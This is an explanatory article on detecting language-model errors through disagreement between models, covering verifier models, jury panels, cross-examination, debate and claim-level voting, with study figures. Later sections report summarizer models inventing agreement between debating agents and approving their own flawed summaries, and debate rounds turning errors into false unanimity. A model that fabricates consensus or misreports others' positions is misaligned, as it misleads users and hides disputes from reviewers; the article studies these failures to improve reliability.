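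Even one round of debate may be too many if a later step relies on disagreement. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a single round removed almost all disagreement, and by round three every wrong decision was unanimous. A separate verification vote corrected errors when held before the debate but had no effect afterward. A system should therefore save the independent first answers and run any such check on them before the agents read one another's replies.

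## Using disagreement between models to flag false answers

A second model can check the first by answering the same question separately, after which a program compares the two answers. The program releases the first model's answer if they match, and otherwise withholds it or sends it for a further check. Neither model reads what the other has written, so neither can persuade the other to abandon a correct answer.

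### What a match tells the user

Suppose the first model is right on 80 of 100 questions. The second model gives the same answer on 85% of those 80 and is wrong on half of the 20 that the first model misses. For questions that both models get wrong, the table compares a 60% rate of matching answers, the average that Kim and colleagues found on the HELM leaderboard, with the one in three expected by chance.

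| Per 100 questions | Wrong answers match 60% of the time | Wrong answers match one time in three |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer, right | 68 | 68 |
| Same answer, wrong | 6 | 3.3 |
| Different answers, first model right | 12 | 12 |
| Different answers, first model wrong | 14 | 16.7 |
| Accuracy when the answers match | 91.9% | 95.3% |
| Share of the first model's errors exposed | 70% | 83% |

A match raises the probability that the answer is right from 80% to 91.9% or 95.3%. A mismatch is much harder to interpret. In the first column, the models disagree on 26 questions. The first model is right on 12 of them, the second on 10, and neither on 4. Replacing the first model's answer with the second's whenever they disagree would lower accuracy from 80% to 78%. The program flags 14 of the first model's wrong answers and 12 of its correct ones, but can't distinguish between them.

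The reliability of matching answers also depends on how hard the questions are. If the first model is right only half the time and the other rates stay the same, disagreement still exposes 70% of its errors, but matching answers are right only 73.9% of the time. A user who tests the method on easy questions will trust matching answers too much on hard ones.

### Calling the second model only in doubtful cases

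Asking two models every question can be expensive, especially if the second is much larger. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, describe a procedure that consults the second model, which they call the verifier, on only some of the questions:

1. The first model answers at a low temperature. This is the answer to be checked.
2. The program draws ten more answers from the same model at temperature 1.0. A small language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another compares every pair and gives each a score from 0 to 1. The program averages the scores and subtracts the result from 1 to get a distance. A distance near 0 means that the answers agree.
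3. If the distance is below a lower threshold, the program accepts the answer. If it is above an upper threshold, the program flags the answer as a hallucination.
4. If the distance lies between the two thresholds, the program draws ten answers from the verifier and compares each of them with each of the first model's ten. A third threshold on this second distance decides whether to accept the answer.

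One of their questions was who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". Llama-3-70B named Elkie Brooks in nine of ten samples and Chris Rea, the correct answer, in one. If matching answers score 1 and others 0, 82 of the 100 comparisons between its answers match (9 × 9 + 1 × 1, counting each answer's comparison with itself), which gives a distance of 0.18. The measured distance was 0.183, so the model looked fairly sure of a false answer. Mixtral-8x7B, a weaker model, named Chris Rea all ten times. Only 10 of the 100 comparisons between the two models' answers match, which gives a distance of 0.90. The measured distance was 0.922.

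The same example shows a weakness of the two-stage procedure. If the lower threshold is above 0.183, the program accepts Elkie Brooks without consulting Mixtral. An error that the first model repeats in every sample has a distance of about 0, so it is the least likely to reach the second stage, even though a second model is most useful against these errors.

Xue and colleagues evaluate the procedure with two measures. The first is **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen correct one. A score unrelated to the truth has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

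The second measure is the average **accuracy among the answers kept**, abbreviated AURAC. The program ranks the answers from least to most doubtful, keeps those above a cutoff and measures their accuracy, then averages the results over all possible cutoffs. Suppose five ranked answers are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Accuracy is 100% with one or two answers kept, 67% with three, 75% with four and 60% with all five, for an average of 80%. A random ranking would average 60%, the accuracy of the whole list. Because the score depends on the model's accuracy as well as the quality of the check, comparing two checks is fair only on the same model's answers.

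The tests covered 20 pairings of five open models on three sets of general-knowledge questions. Xue and colleagues first trained a neural network to extract as much as possible from comparisons among one model's own answers. Existing methods already performed nearly as well, so a better way of comparing the same answers could add little. Adding the verifier did help, and with Llama-3-70B in that role, the largest gain in AUROC averaged 0.10 on two of the question sets and 0.07 on the third. A gain of 0.10 means that, out of every hundred pairs of one false and one correct answer, the score ranks ten more pairs correctly.

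Even when checking only doubtful cases, the program had to call the verifier on 40% to 49% of the questions to get 70% of the gain, and on 72% to 87% to get 95% of it. The extra compute, as a multiple of that used to sample the first model alone, is roughly the share of questions sent to the verifier times the ratio of the verifier's size to the first model's. A verifier ten times the size of the first model, called on 40% of questions, therefore adds about four times the original compute.

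A weaker verifier also improved detection, although calling it on every question was worse than calling it on some. A weak model's different answer can be a useful warning even if the model isn't good enough to choose between answers. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, models picked one of eight solutions to competition mathematics problems. Accuracy was 2.3 points lower when a weaker model from another family chose than when the first model chose for itself, and 3.5 points higher when a stronger one chose.

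The verifier should preferably come from a different model family from the model it checks. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025, also circulated as *Beyond Solving*) covered 37 models and nine benchmarks and found that checking across families worked better than self-checking or checking within a family. The benefit shrank as the two models became more similar. *Beyond Self-Checking* reports correlations of 0.54 across families and 0.77 within the same family.

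### How often confident answers are wrong

The first stage of Xue and colleagues' procedure relies on a model's agreement with itself. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested how well this agreement predicts correctness. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course drew 50 samples per question from three sizes of GPT-4.1, 265,000 in total. Ding measured agreement as the share of the 50 samples that gave the most frequent answer. The questions came from GPQA and from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

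For every model, prompt and test, majority answers were correct more often when more samples agreed, but the relationship was weak. Rank correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would mean that agreement ranked the answers perfectly. The table shows the GPQA results when at least 80% of the samples agreed.

| Model | Majority wrong, all questions | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Majority wrong on those |
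|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

(The participants ran these comparisons on partly different questions. The second and fourth rows used the same ones.)

The largest model was wrong on 52% of all questions and on 48% of those where its samples agreed. Its samples agreed on most questions, whether the answer was right or wrong, so agreement was a poor sign of accuracy. The middle model was slightly more accurate, and its samples disagreed more often when it was wrong. Ding suggests that later training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be true, but did not test this explanation.

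Some of the agreement on GPQA reflected an option's letter rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer stayed the same on only 35% of them. The model also chose option D about 16% of the time, regardless of content, instead of the expected 25%. A program that uses multiple-choice questions should therefore shuffle the options between samples, so that a preference for a letter shows up as disagreement.

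Agreement between models from different companies was not much safer to rely on. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both answered 15 questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as expected from each model's general preference for certain letters. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions both got wrong. With Claude Opus 4.7, it was 6 of 12, which could be due to chance.

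Each Claude model gave the same answer as GPT-4.1 on between 48% and 63% of the questions, which is at most 29 questions. So at least a third of the answers that GPT-4.1 shared with Haiku or Sonnet (10 of 29) were wrong according to the answer key, as were at least a fifth of those it shared with Opus. These numbers are small, the questions are very hard, and Ding found that a few appear to be ambiguous or mislabeled. The main experiment also used models that don't reason at length before answering. The Claude models do reason internally, but Opus gave the wrong answer on 36% of the questions where at least 80% of its samples agreed.

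Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. A program that stopped once a consensus had formed used 60% fewer samples than one that always took 50, and its majority answers were wrong just as often.

### Panels that accept the same false claims

Comparing models' answers can't reveal a mistake that all the models make. Zhou and Lin (2026) measured in *JuryProbe* how often this happens when models judge whether a claim is true. They took true claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and made false ones by changing a number or a name. Three small models from different companies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B) judged each claim without access to any source.

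Zhou and Lin measure the effect of shared errors with a ratio they call the lift, which is the rate at which all the judges accept a false claim divided by the rate expected if they judged independently. If three judges each accept 40% of false claims independently, all three will accept 0.4³ = 6.4% of them. If all three actually accept 16%, the lift is 2.5.

Among false claims that GPT-4o could detect, all three judges accepted 15.9% of those with a changed number. This is a lift of 3.13, meaning 3.13 times the rate expected if the judges erred independently. For changed names the lift was 18.13, but the judges unanimously accepted only 3.1% of the claims. A user deciding whether the panel is good enough needs the unanimous acceptance rate rather than the lift, because the rate measures how many false claims get through.

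Consulting a source only when the judges disagree can't catch a false claim that all of them accept. Zhou and Lin compared this rule with others on sets of 150 true and 150 false claims. In a source check, the same three judges voted again using a trusted text, so each claim checked took three calls.

| Rule | Changed numbers: false accepted | True accepted | Extra calls | Changed names: false accepted | True accepted | Extra calls |
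|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no source | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 | 11.9% | 63.9% | 0 |
| Check claims the judges disagree on | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 | 3.5% | 84.1% | 306 |
| Check claims the majority accepts | 0% | 58.1% | 454 | 0% | 63.9% | 341 |
| Check every claim | 0% | 100% | 900 | 0% | 100% | 900 |

Checking disagreements recovered many true claims the majority had rejected, but let through every false claim the judges had accepted unanimously. Checking accepted claims stopped all the false ones for about the same number of calls, but could not recover true claims the majority had rejected. Based on these figures, combining the two by checking everything except unanimous rejections would do better than either. In the number test, it would accept no false claims and 76.2% of the true ones, using about 630 calls.

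The perfect scores in the table depend on having the right source. Zhou and Lin's references directly contradicted the altered claims, which made the check easy. When a simple keyword search supplied the evidence for scientific claims, the check reduced the share of false claims accepted from 21.1% to about 2%. But it also reduced the share of true claims accepted from 59.5% to about 30%, because the search often missed the evidence and the judges then rejected the claim.

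A panel of larger models, two with about 70 billion parameters and one with 27 billion, unanimously accepted 21 of 190 false scientific claims, compared with 10 for the panel of smaller models.

JuryProbe tests whether a panel's acceptances need checking against sources. It uses a set of claims with known answers and turns the source check on if the judges' errors are correlated, the lift is above 1.5 and chance is an unlikely explanation. On self-contradictory claims, the judges shared few errors and the test left the check off, which avoided about 85 source lookups per 300 claims. This result applies only to claims like those in the test, so a user has to repeat the test whenever the kind of claim changes. When Zhou and Lin left the check off but switched to claims with changed numbers, the panel accepted 42.9% of the false claims.

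Models can also make the same error because they misread the question in the same way. *PROVE* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a brain scan and the question "Which hemisphere is abnormal?" By convention, the patient's left side appears on the right of the image. Three of four leading models answered "right" for a lesion on the patient's left, and methods based on repeated answers gave the error a risk of zero. *PROVE* has the model describe the image without the original question, compares the description with the answer, and selects different checks for different kinds of question. On 8,048 test cases, its AUROC was 0.821, which was 0.159 higher than that of the best competing method.

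### Choosing what to withhold

Withholding doubtful answers makes the remaining ones more accurate without correcting any of them. In the worked case with a 60% match rate, accuracy among the released answers rises from 80% to 91.9%, but the number of correct answers reaching the user falls from 80 to 68. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, published in November 2026, found the same pattern in a test of six layers of checks on data records. Voting and self-correction withheld doubtful records but did not recover accuracy. The article recommends tracking yield (how much usable output the system delivers) as well as accuracy, replacing generated values with fixed lookups where possible, and improving the initial data extraction before adding more checks.

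How much to withhold depends on what errors cost. Let E be the cost of releasing a wrong answer and W the cost of withholding an answer, including the cost of getting it elsewhere. If a share w of the answers in some group is wrong, releasing one of them costs wE on average. The program should release the group if

w < W / E

In the worked case, 8.1% of the matching answers and 53.8% of the non-matching answers are wrong. Releasing only the matching answers is therefore the best rule if an error is between 1.9 and 12.3 times as bad as a withheld answer. The table shows the total loss per 100 questions with W set to 1.

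| Rule | Error costs 1.5 | Error costs 10 | Error costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 30 | 200 | 400 |
| Withhold when the models differ | 35 | 86 | 146 |
| Withhold everything | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If an error is only slightly worse than a missing answer, as it might be for a user looking for ideas, the check isn't worth using. If an error is 20 times as bad, even an answer the two models agree on is too risky to release, and the system needs a better check.

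A score such as Xue and colleagues' distance lets the user choose which answers to release more precisely than a match-or-mismatch test does. The user runs the system on questions with known answers, groups the results into bands by score, and measures the share of errors in each band. Answers are then released if they fall in a band where that share is below W/E. A stated confidence of 90% can't replace this measured error rate.

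Strict thresholds need many test questions. If a band of n answers contains no errors, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, by a common rule of thumb at 95% confidence. If an error is 50 times as bad as a withheld answer, the error rate must be below 2% to justify answering, and confirming that takes about 150 answers with no errors. The user should also test the threshold on a second set of questions.

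The same reasoning applies to a paid check. In Zhou and Lin's number test, checking the accepted claims took about 151 source lookups and stopped 64 false claims, so checking was worthwhile if a lookup cost less than 42% as much as accepting a false claim. For changed names, about 114 lookups stopped 18 false claims, which lowers the limit to 16%.

### Debate, search or a person

When two models disagree, the next step should be a check that can settle the question. The right check depends on the kind of question.

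Debate is worth trying on arithmetic, logic puzzles and other questions where agents can check each other's steps. For a single fact such as a birthplace, debate may only replace a useful disagreement with a false consensus.

A search is the better choice for names, dates, quotations and other facts that a document can confirm. The judge should see the retrieved passage and be able to answer that it doesn't settle the question. Otherwise, a failed search can look like evidence that a claim is false, as it did in Zhou and Lin's test with the keyword search. If accepting a false answer would have serious consequences, the search should also cover some or all of the answers on which the models agree.

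A person should decide when good sources conflict, when no source is available or when an error would do serious harm. There can be many such cases. For Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks*, a fact-checking platform asked five leading models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate 1,000 claims from its users on a five-point scale from true to false. The models disagreed on 63% of the 997 claims that all five rated, so sending every disagreement to a person would leave most of the claims for human review.

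Most of these disagreements were about degree. On 23% of the claims, the most distant verdicts were at least two steps apart on the scale, and a reviewer could start with those. The models' stated confidence did not help identify them, because 76% of all answers came with a confidence of 9 or 10 out of 10. The claims had no verified answers, so Lenz's study measures only disagreement and makes no claim about which verdicts were right.

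**A larger model** is a common fourth option, but the user should first test whether it answers the doubtful questions more accurately. Ding simulated a system that passed uncertain GPQA questions from smaller to larger versions of GPT-4.1, and its accuracy reached at most 36%. Using the middle model for every question gave 40%, because the largest model was more consistent but no more accurate.

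Once a check has settled a question, the program should give the verified answer to every agent that will keep working with it. In *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, Gupta (2026) models 16 stored copies of a yes-or-no fact, where each update overwrites one copy with the majority of three others drawn at random. If 14 copies start out wrong, correcting randomly chosen copies takes 23 checks to give a 95% chance that the truth eventually prevails, because some checks land on copies that are already right and the remaining wrong copies can spread again. Looking the fact up once and writing it to all 16 copies avoids the problem. The calculation assumes that agents follow majorities, and in experiments with real language models, Gupta found no clear difference between ways of scheduling the checks.

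### Products that query several models

Companies now sell this kind of comparison to ordinary users. In February 2026, the AI search company Perplexity introduced Model Council. According to AINews, it sends a question to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0, and another model then compares their answers, resolves conflicts and writes a combined answer that shows where they agreed and disagreed. The launch description on Product Hunt advertises "a higher-confidence answer".

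Microsoft offers a feature with the same name in Researcher, the research tool in its Copilot assistant, as part of an early-access program. The feature gives the same question to research agents based on GPT and Claude. The user gets both full reports and a third model's summary of where they agree, where they diverge and what each contributes. With both reports, the user can see what each model wrote and doesn't have to rely on the third model's account of a disagreement. If a model combines the reports into a single answer instead, it may settle a conflict wrongly, and the user can't check the original reports.

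The companies' accounts explain how these products work but offer little evidence that the products reduce errors. Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026) reports that Perplexity based the feature on internal data showing that models' performance varies between tasks such as coding, research and creative work. That variation is a reason to have more than one model available, but the data don't measure how often the council is right. In an article on AI advice for executives, Thomson Reuters discusses Perplexity's product, warns that agreement can be dangerous, and recommends designing such systems to preserve disagreement.

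A useful test would measure how often the answers are right when all the models agree, how many of the errors are flagged by disagreement, and how accurate the combined answer is compared with the best single model's. A buyer can estimate all three with a few hundred questions that have known answers.

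## Checking long answers claim by claim

Most of the checks so far compare short answers. Biographies and reports can't be put to a vote in the same way because no two versions match, and they also contain many claims. For *FActScore* (2023), annotators split biographies written by three language model systems into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. The systems averaged between 26 and 41 atomic facts per biography. If a text makes 30 claims and each has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, only 21% of such texts contain no errors (0.95³⁰ = 0.21). Judging each text as a whole would mean rejecting most of them without learning which sentences to fix.

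A program can compare different models' answers on each claim, have one model question another about a claim, or have agents read one another's whole drafts and then revise their own.

### Voting on claims

*Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* (2024) describes a method that draws several answers from one model, splits each into claims and groups similar claims together. It keeps the groups that appear most consistently and merges them into a new answer. Each sentence counts as one claim because using a language model to split the answers more finely would cost too much. The same steps work with drafts from different models.

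The user has to decide how many drafts must contain a claim for it to be included in the final text. In the invented example below, five drafts contain 24 true claims and 16 false ones. Precision is the share of claims in the final text that are true, and recall is the share of the 24 true claims that the final text includes.

| Keep claims found in | True claims | False claims | Precision | Recall |
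|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three drafts | 12 | 2 | 86% | 50% |
| At least two drafts | 18 | 6 | 75% | 75% |
| Any draft | 24 | 16 | 60% | 100% |

The strictest rule gives the most accurate text, so a test that measures only precision would rank it first, but it loses half of the true claims. A short biography leaves out most of what a model knows, so a draft that omits a claim doesn't contradict it. Before deleting a claim that appears in only one draft, a program can ask each model about it directly.

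The FINCH-ZK system, built at Amazon, separates contradiction from silence. Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, describe these steps:

1. Several models answer the original prompt or a reworded version of it.
2. A judge model compares each sentence of the answer under test with each of these samples. A contradiction scores 1, support scores 0, and a sample that doesn't settle the matter scores 0.5.
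3. The program takes a weighted average of the scores for each sentence and flags every sentence whose average isn't clearly low.
4. Another model rewrites only the flagged sentences, using the judge's description of each error. It then reads the samples and revises the whole text so that it fits together.

A true fact that no sample mentions scores 0.5, so FINCH-ZK sends it for correction along with the suspected errors.

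The researchers tested the system on 847 answers in which people had marked the errors. Of the sentences the system marked as false, 45.8% were false, and it found 53.1% of all the false sentences. When all the samples came from Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 43.2% and 55.3%, so using several models made little difference in identifying false sentences. Using several models helped more in deciding whether an answer contained any error, raising precision from 77.2% to 83.8%.

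FINCH-ZK's corrections raised Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy on 198 graduate-level science questions from 71.7% to 75.8%. Self-consistency reached 73.2%, or about five fewer correct answers. For Llama 4 Maverick, 76.8% of the corrected responses had the right final answer, but a judge model rated 90.9% of the full responses accurate. A response with a wrong final answer can't be fully accurate, so either the judge rated many false responses accurate or the program that extracted the final answers missed many correct ones.

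Checking claims separately can also miss errors in how they fit together. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) tested biographies for 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia. A model can combine one person's career with the awards of another person with the same name. Each sentence can then pass its own check because it is true of one of them, even though the biography as a whole is wrong. A claim should therefore identify the person by more than a name, for example by field and year of birth.

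### Cross-examination

Comparing drafts doesn't expose a false claim that appears in all of them. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) test a claim by questioning the model that made it, as a lawyer cross-examines a witness. The examiner can be a different model or the same model with a different prompt.

1. The examiner reads the claim and writes questions about it. The program puts them one at a time to the examinee, the model that made the claim.
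2. The examiner reads the answers and may ask follow-up questions. This continues until it has no more questions or reaches a limit of five turns.
3. The examiner decides whether the claim is correct. If it gives no clear verdict, which happened in 9% to 15% of cases, the program rejects the claim.

In one example, a model claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asked who the god of marriage was, the model answered Hymenaeus and described Hera as the goddess of marriage. The examiner judged the original claim incorrect. The two answers did contradict each other, but the verdict depends on the difference between "god" and "goddess".

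Cohen and colleagues tested the method on four sets of factual questions with models from 2022 and 2023. The table shows how well GPT-3 detected its own false claims on two of the sets. Precision is the share of rejected claims that were false, and recall is the share of false claims that the method rejected.

| Method | TriviaQA: precision | Recall | Natural Questions: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
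| Asking "Are you sure?" | 80.3% | 19.8% | 74.9% | 20.7% |
| One examination | 81.6% | 64.6% | 70.5% | 66.6% |
| Majority of three examinations | 83.1% | 72.1% | 79.3% | 76.8% |
| Without follow-up questions | 78.7% | 64.8% | 66.6% | 70.1% |

GPT-3 was right on 74.2% of the TriviaQA questions. At that rate, 258 of every 1,000 claims would be false. Examining each claim three times would reject about 186 of the false claims and 38 of the true ones, and 91% of the remaining claims would be true.

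Cohen and colleagues conclude that the follow-up questions are important, but they compare the version without them (the last row) with a majority vote over three examinations. That version's result is close to the result of one full examination. If it also examined each claim only once, most of the difference comes from repeating the examination and voting.

The method fails when a model's false answers are consistent with one another. One model generated the claim that an octahedron has eight vertices, when it has six, and gave the same number when the examiner checked. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations and found that in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had given at least one false answer. Some questions also asked for evidence, which a model without access to documents can only invent.

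The examiner asked six or seven questions per claim on average. A biography with 30 claims would need about 200 questions, or 600 if each claim were examined three times, so cross-examination makes most sense for the few claims that matter most or that the drafts disagree on.

Later studies have developed related methods instead of repeating this experiment. *InterrogateLLM* (2024) asks a model to reconstruct the question from the answer. The reconstructed questions tend to vary if the answer is a hallucination. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) studied how good the follow-up questions are. Evaluators gave 45% of the best examiner's questions the top score and counted 30% as failures. A weak examiner could therefore miss a contradiction by asking the wrong questions.

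### What revision does to a biography

Agents can revise whole drafts without splitting the text, but each agent then decides which disputed facts to keep. Du and colleagues show this with two biographies of the computer scientist David S. Johnson. The table shows the specific statements in the published excerpts before and after one revision. A dash means the statement appears in neither version of that agent's text.

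| Statement about Johnson | True? | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree from Dartmouth | No, from Amherst | removed | – |
| PhD from MIT in 1973 | Yes | removed | – |
| Turing Award in 2013 | No | kept | – |
| Knuth Prize | Yes | added | removed |
| Elected to the National Academy of Engineering in 2006 | No, in 2016 | added | removed |
| SIGMOD Innovations Award | No | – | removed |
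| Worked at Columbia and AT&T | Yes | – | added |
| Worked at Cornell | No | – | added |

The revision removed two false statements completely, but it also removed the correct statement about the PhD. Agent 1 kept the Turing Award, although Agent 2 had not mentioned it, and copied the wrong election year from Agent 2. Agent 2 dropped that error, but it also dropped the correct statement about the Knuth Prize and introduced a new error about Cornell. The agents therefore didn't converge on the facts they had in common. The excerpts show only three statements from each version, so some of the missing statements may appear elsewhere in the biographies.

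Another algorithms researcher, Donald B. Johnson, did earn a PhD at Cornell and teach at Dartmouth. The model may have mixed up the two men, as in the combined biographies that *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* describes.

In another of Du and colleagues' examples, the agents did converge, but partly on errors. Two agents wrote biographies of Stephen Bourne, who created the Bourne shell, a Unix program. One also credited him with the later program bash, which Brian Fox wrote. The other gave him a 1983 award that went to Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie for Unix. After one exchange, both biographies linked Bourne to bash and to the award. A claim vote at that point would have counted two agents for each error instead of one, which is another reason to run the vote on the first drafts.

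Deleting facts can also raise a biography's score. Du and colleagues used a model to judge whether each biography was consistent with each fact on a reference list. It could answer yes, no or uncertain, and the score appears to leave out the uncertain cases. Suppose a biography matches six of ten reference facts, contradicts three and omits one. It scores 6/9, or 67%. If the agents delete the three wrong statements, the score rises to 100%. If they then delete three correct statements, the score stays at 100%, although the biography now covers only three of the ten facts.

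The published token counts suggest that the agents did cut a lot. A single agent wrote 221 tokens per biography, while a debate wrote 967 tokens across three first drafts and three revisions. If the first drafts were as long as a single agent's, the revisions averaged about 100 tokens, less than half the length of the drafts. Some of debate's lead over a single agent on this task may therefore come from shorter final texts. A better test would report precision and recall separately, or compare texts of the same length.

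### Errors in clinical explanations

An agent can also choose the right answer and support it with false statements. This matters in medicine, where a doctor may act on the explanation as well as the conclusion. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, compared a single agent with three ways of combining several copies of the same model:

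- Panel: three specialists answer independently. A moderator keeps only conclusions that at least two of them support.
- Debate: three agents debate for two rounds, and an aggregator writes the final answer.
- Hierarchy: a small version of Mixture-of-Agents, with two layers of three agents and an aggregator.

A judge model split each explanation into claims and checked them for two kinds of error. Factual errors, such as the claim that metformin is the first-line treatment for type 1 diabetes, contradict medical knowledge or have no support in the reference texts. Faithfulness errors contradict the patient's documents or another part of the same explanation. For example, an explanation might say that a patient's kidneys work normally and then recommend adjusting a dose for kidney disease.

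The researchers used four models on three tasks with 200 cases each. The table shows the average percentage of claims with an error for the models with the highest and lowest rates. The exam questions measure factual errors, and the questions about patient notes measure faithfulness errors.

| Task and model | One agent | Panel | Debate | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, GPT-5.4-mini | 15.3 | 13.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
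| Exam questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 29.7 | 32.6 | 35.1 | 32.5 |
| Patient notes, GPT-5.4-mini | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Patient notes, Llama-3.2-3B | 14.2 | 13.9 | 15.2 | 14.6 |

Across all models and tasks, groups had better task scores than a single agent in 23 of 36 comparisons. But only 12 of the 36 differences in error rates were too large to attribute to chance. Four were decreases, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and eight were increases with the other three models. Changing the model affected the error rate far more than changing the arrangement, and going from three agents to seven made almost no difference.

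One kind of error could also fall while another rose. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on the exam questions, the panel lowered the share of claims contradicted by a reference from 5.6% to 4.9%, but the share that no reference could confirm or refute rose from 14.7% to 17.4%. A single error rate would hide this. The unconfirmed share is a less reliable measure, however, because some of those claims may be true but absent from the reference texts.

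Jang and colleagues then replaced only the aggregator in the hierarchy. When GPT-5.4-mini combined answers from Llama agents, contradicted claims on the exam questions fell from 14.8% to 4.4%, about the same as the 4.2% for GPT-5.4-mini alone. When a Llama aggregator instead read answers from GPT-5.4-mini, the rate was 3.1%. One strong model in either position kept errors low, but adding the weak model brought no clear benefit over using the strong one alone.

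The researchers also showed each model its own errors from the single-agent test. GPT-5.4-mini cut its contradicted claims by 53%, while Llama did not measurably improve. This could explain why only GPT-5.4-mini benefited from working in a group, although four models are too few to establish it. The models also had more help than they would get in a debate, because the researchers told them which claims were wrong and, on the exam questions, what reference text contradicted them.

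The judge's labels are uncertain as well. Two human annotators agreed on only 64% of the factual labels, and the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The study also didn't count omissions, so a group could lower its error rate by leaving out a finding that the doctor needs.

### Judging the same evidence

Agents that read different sources may disagree because one found better evidence. In the fact-checking test described earlier, Pavlíček and colleagues ruled this out by giving every procedure the same passages. These passages mix the evidence for each claim with passages about other claims.

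The Tribunal is a system of arguing roles and an auditor. In the test, its outcome depended on the auditor's model and hardly at all on the models that proposed arguments. But a larger auditor, or one from another model family, didn't make its verdicts more reliable. When the Tribunal reached a verdict, it was right 77% to 81% of the time, whichever models filled the roles.

The combined system, which falls back on a single judge when the Tribunal reaches no verdict, improved every judge by 3 to 10 percentage points. It also overturned 4% to 5% of the judges' correct verdicts. For the smallest judge, which gained nine correct verdicts overall, this means the Tribunal corrected about 17 errors and introduced about eight.

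Pavlíček and colleagues then removed the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims. The judges and the Tribunal should have declined to give a verdict, but they still gave one on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been right, because a model can remember a well-known claim from training. But a report that presents the passages as the basis for those verdicts would still be misleading.

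### Agreement that never happened

Even if agents preserve their disagreements throughout a debate, the model that writes the final report can remove them. For example, one agent's answer might list Johnson as a winner of the Turing Award, while another's lists him as a winner of the Knuth Prize. The report might then state that the agents agree he won the field's highest honors. Neither answer contains that claim, and readers can no longer see that there is a dispute to check.

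In *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, Masłowski and Chudziak (2026) checked summaries of simulated debates in a crisis committee with a fixed budget. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the summaries, and a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each sentence followed from the record, including the documents the agents had retrieved. In debates with severe conflict, the record supported only 29% of the sentences in the first summaries.

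The system sent the unsupported sentences back to the summarizer for correction up to three times, which raised the supported share to 62%. If less than 95% of a summary was supported after that, the system replaced it with a divergence report listing the unresolved claims. This happened in 75% of the debates with severe conflict and 60% of those with mild conflict.

These figures don't show how often ordinary summaries contain false agreements, because the prompt pushed the summarizer toward a consensus and gave it no way to report that there was none. Conflict can't fully explain the low support, since support was even lower, at 18%, in the first summaries of mild debates. The checker may have rejected harmless linking sentences or recommendations as well as false agreements. Masłowski and Chudziak note that the measurements rely on a language model's judgment and that human annotators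 still need to check them.

The choice of checker mattered too. When Gemini 3 Flash checked its own summaries, it wrongly approved 85.6% of the unsafe compromises, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 63.3% of the same texts. In a study with 33 people, two thirds found the ordinary summary more fluent. But for a complete deadlock, they rated their trust in the divergence report at 3.27 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.45 for the invented compromise.

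A simpler precaution is to let the summarizer report disagreements between agents and require it to name the agents behind each claim. A program can then check the saved replies to see whether those agents made the claim, but this doesn't show that the claim is true.

### When agents can look things up

Agents with access to sources can check more than one another's assertions, but they may find the wrong page or misread the right one. In two earlier trials by Pavlíček and colleagues, with 100 claims each, the Tribunal could search for more evidence during a hearing. Both times it gave three fewer correct verdicts than a single judge and made 12 to 13 times as many model calls. It did worse because it failed to reach verdicts on some claims, not because it overturned correct ones. The single judge was a weak baseline, since it was right less often than a program that always gave the same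 verdict.

Pavlíček and colleagues also describe two debate systems for checking claims against evidence. In DebateCV, two agents argue opposite sides before a moderator. The moderator tended to give neutral verdicts even when the evidence was decisive, until it was trained on artificial debates. In PROClaim, agents search for more evidence as the debate develops. In a test on small samples, its three judges, which came from different model families, disagreed on about half of the claims. Masłowski and Chudziak report that retrieved documents don't prevent a summarizer from inventing agreement.

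Grainulation's *Verify, Then Vote* (2026) tests models that look things up but don't debate. Five small models, each with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, answered the same short questions. Each wrote a search query, received five passages and cited up to three of them for its answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then judged whether each cited passage, read on its own, supported the answer. The program started with the most common answer and switched to a different one only if a cited passage supported the different answer.

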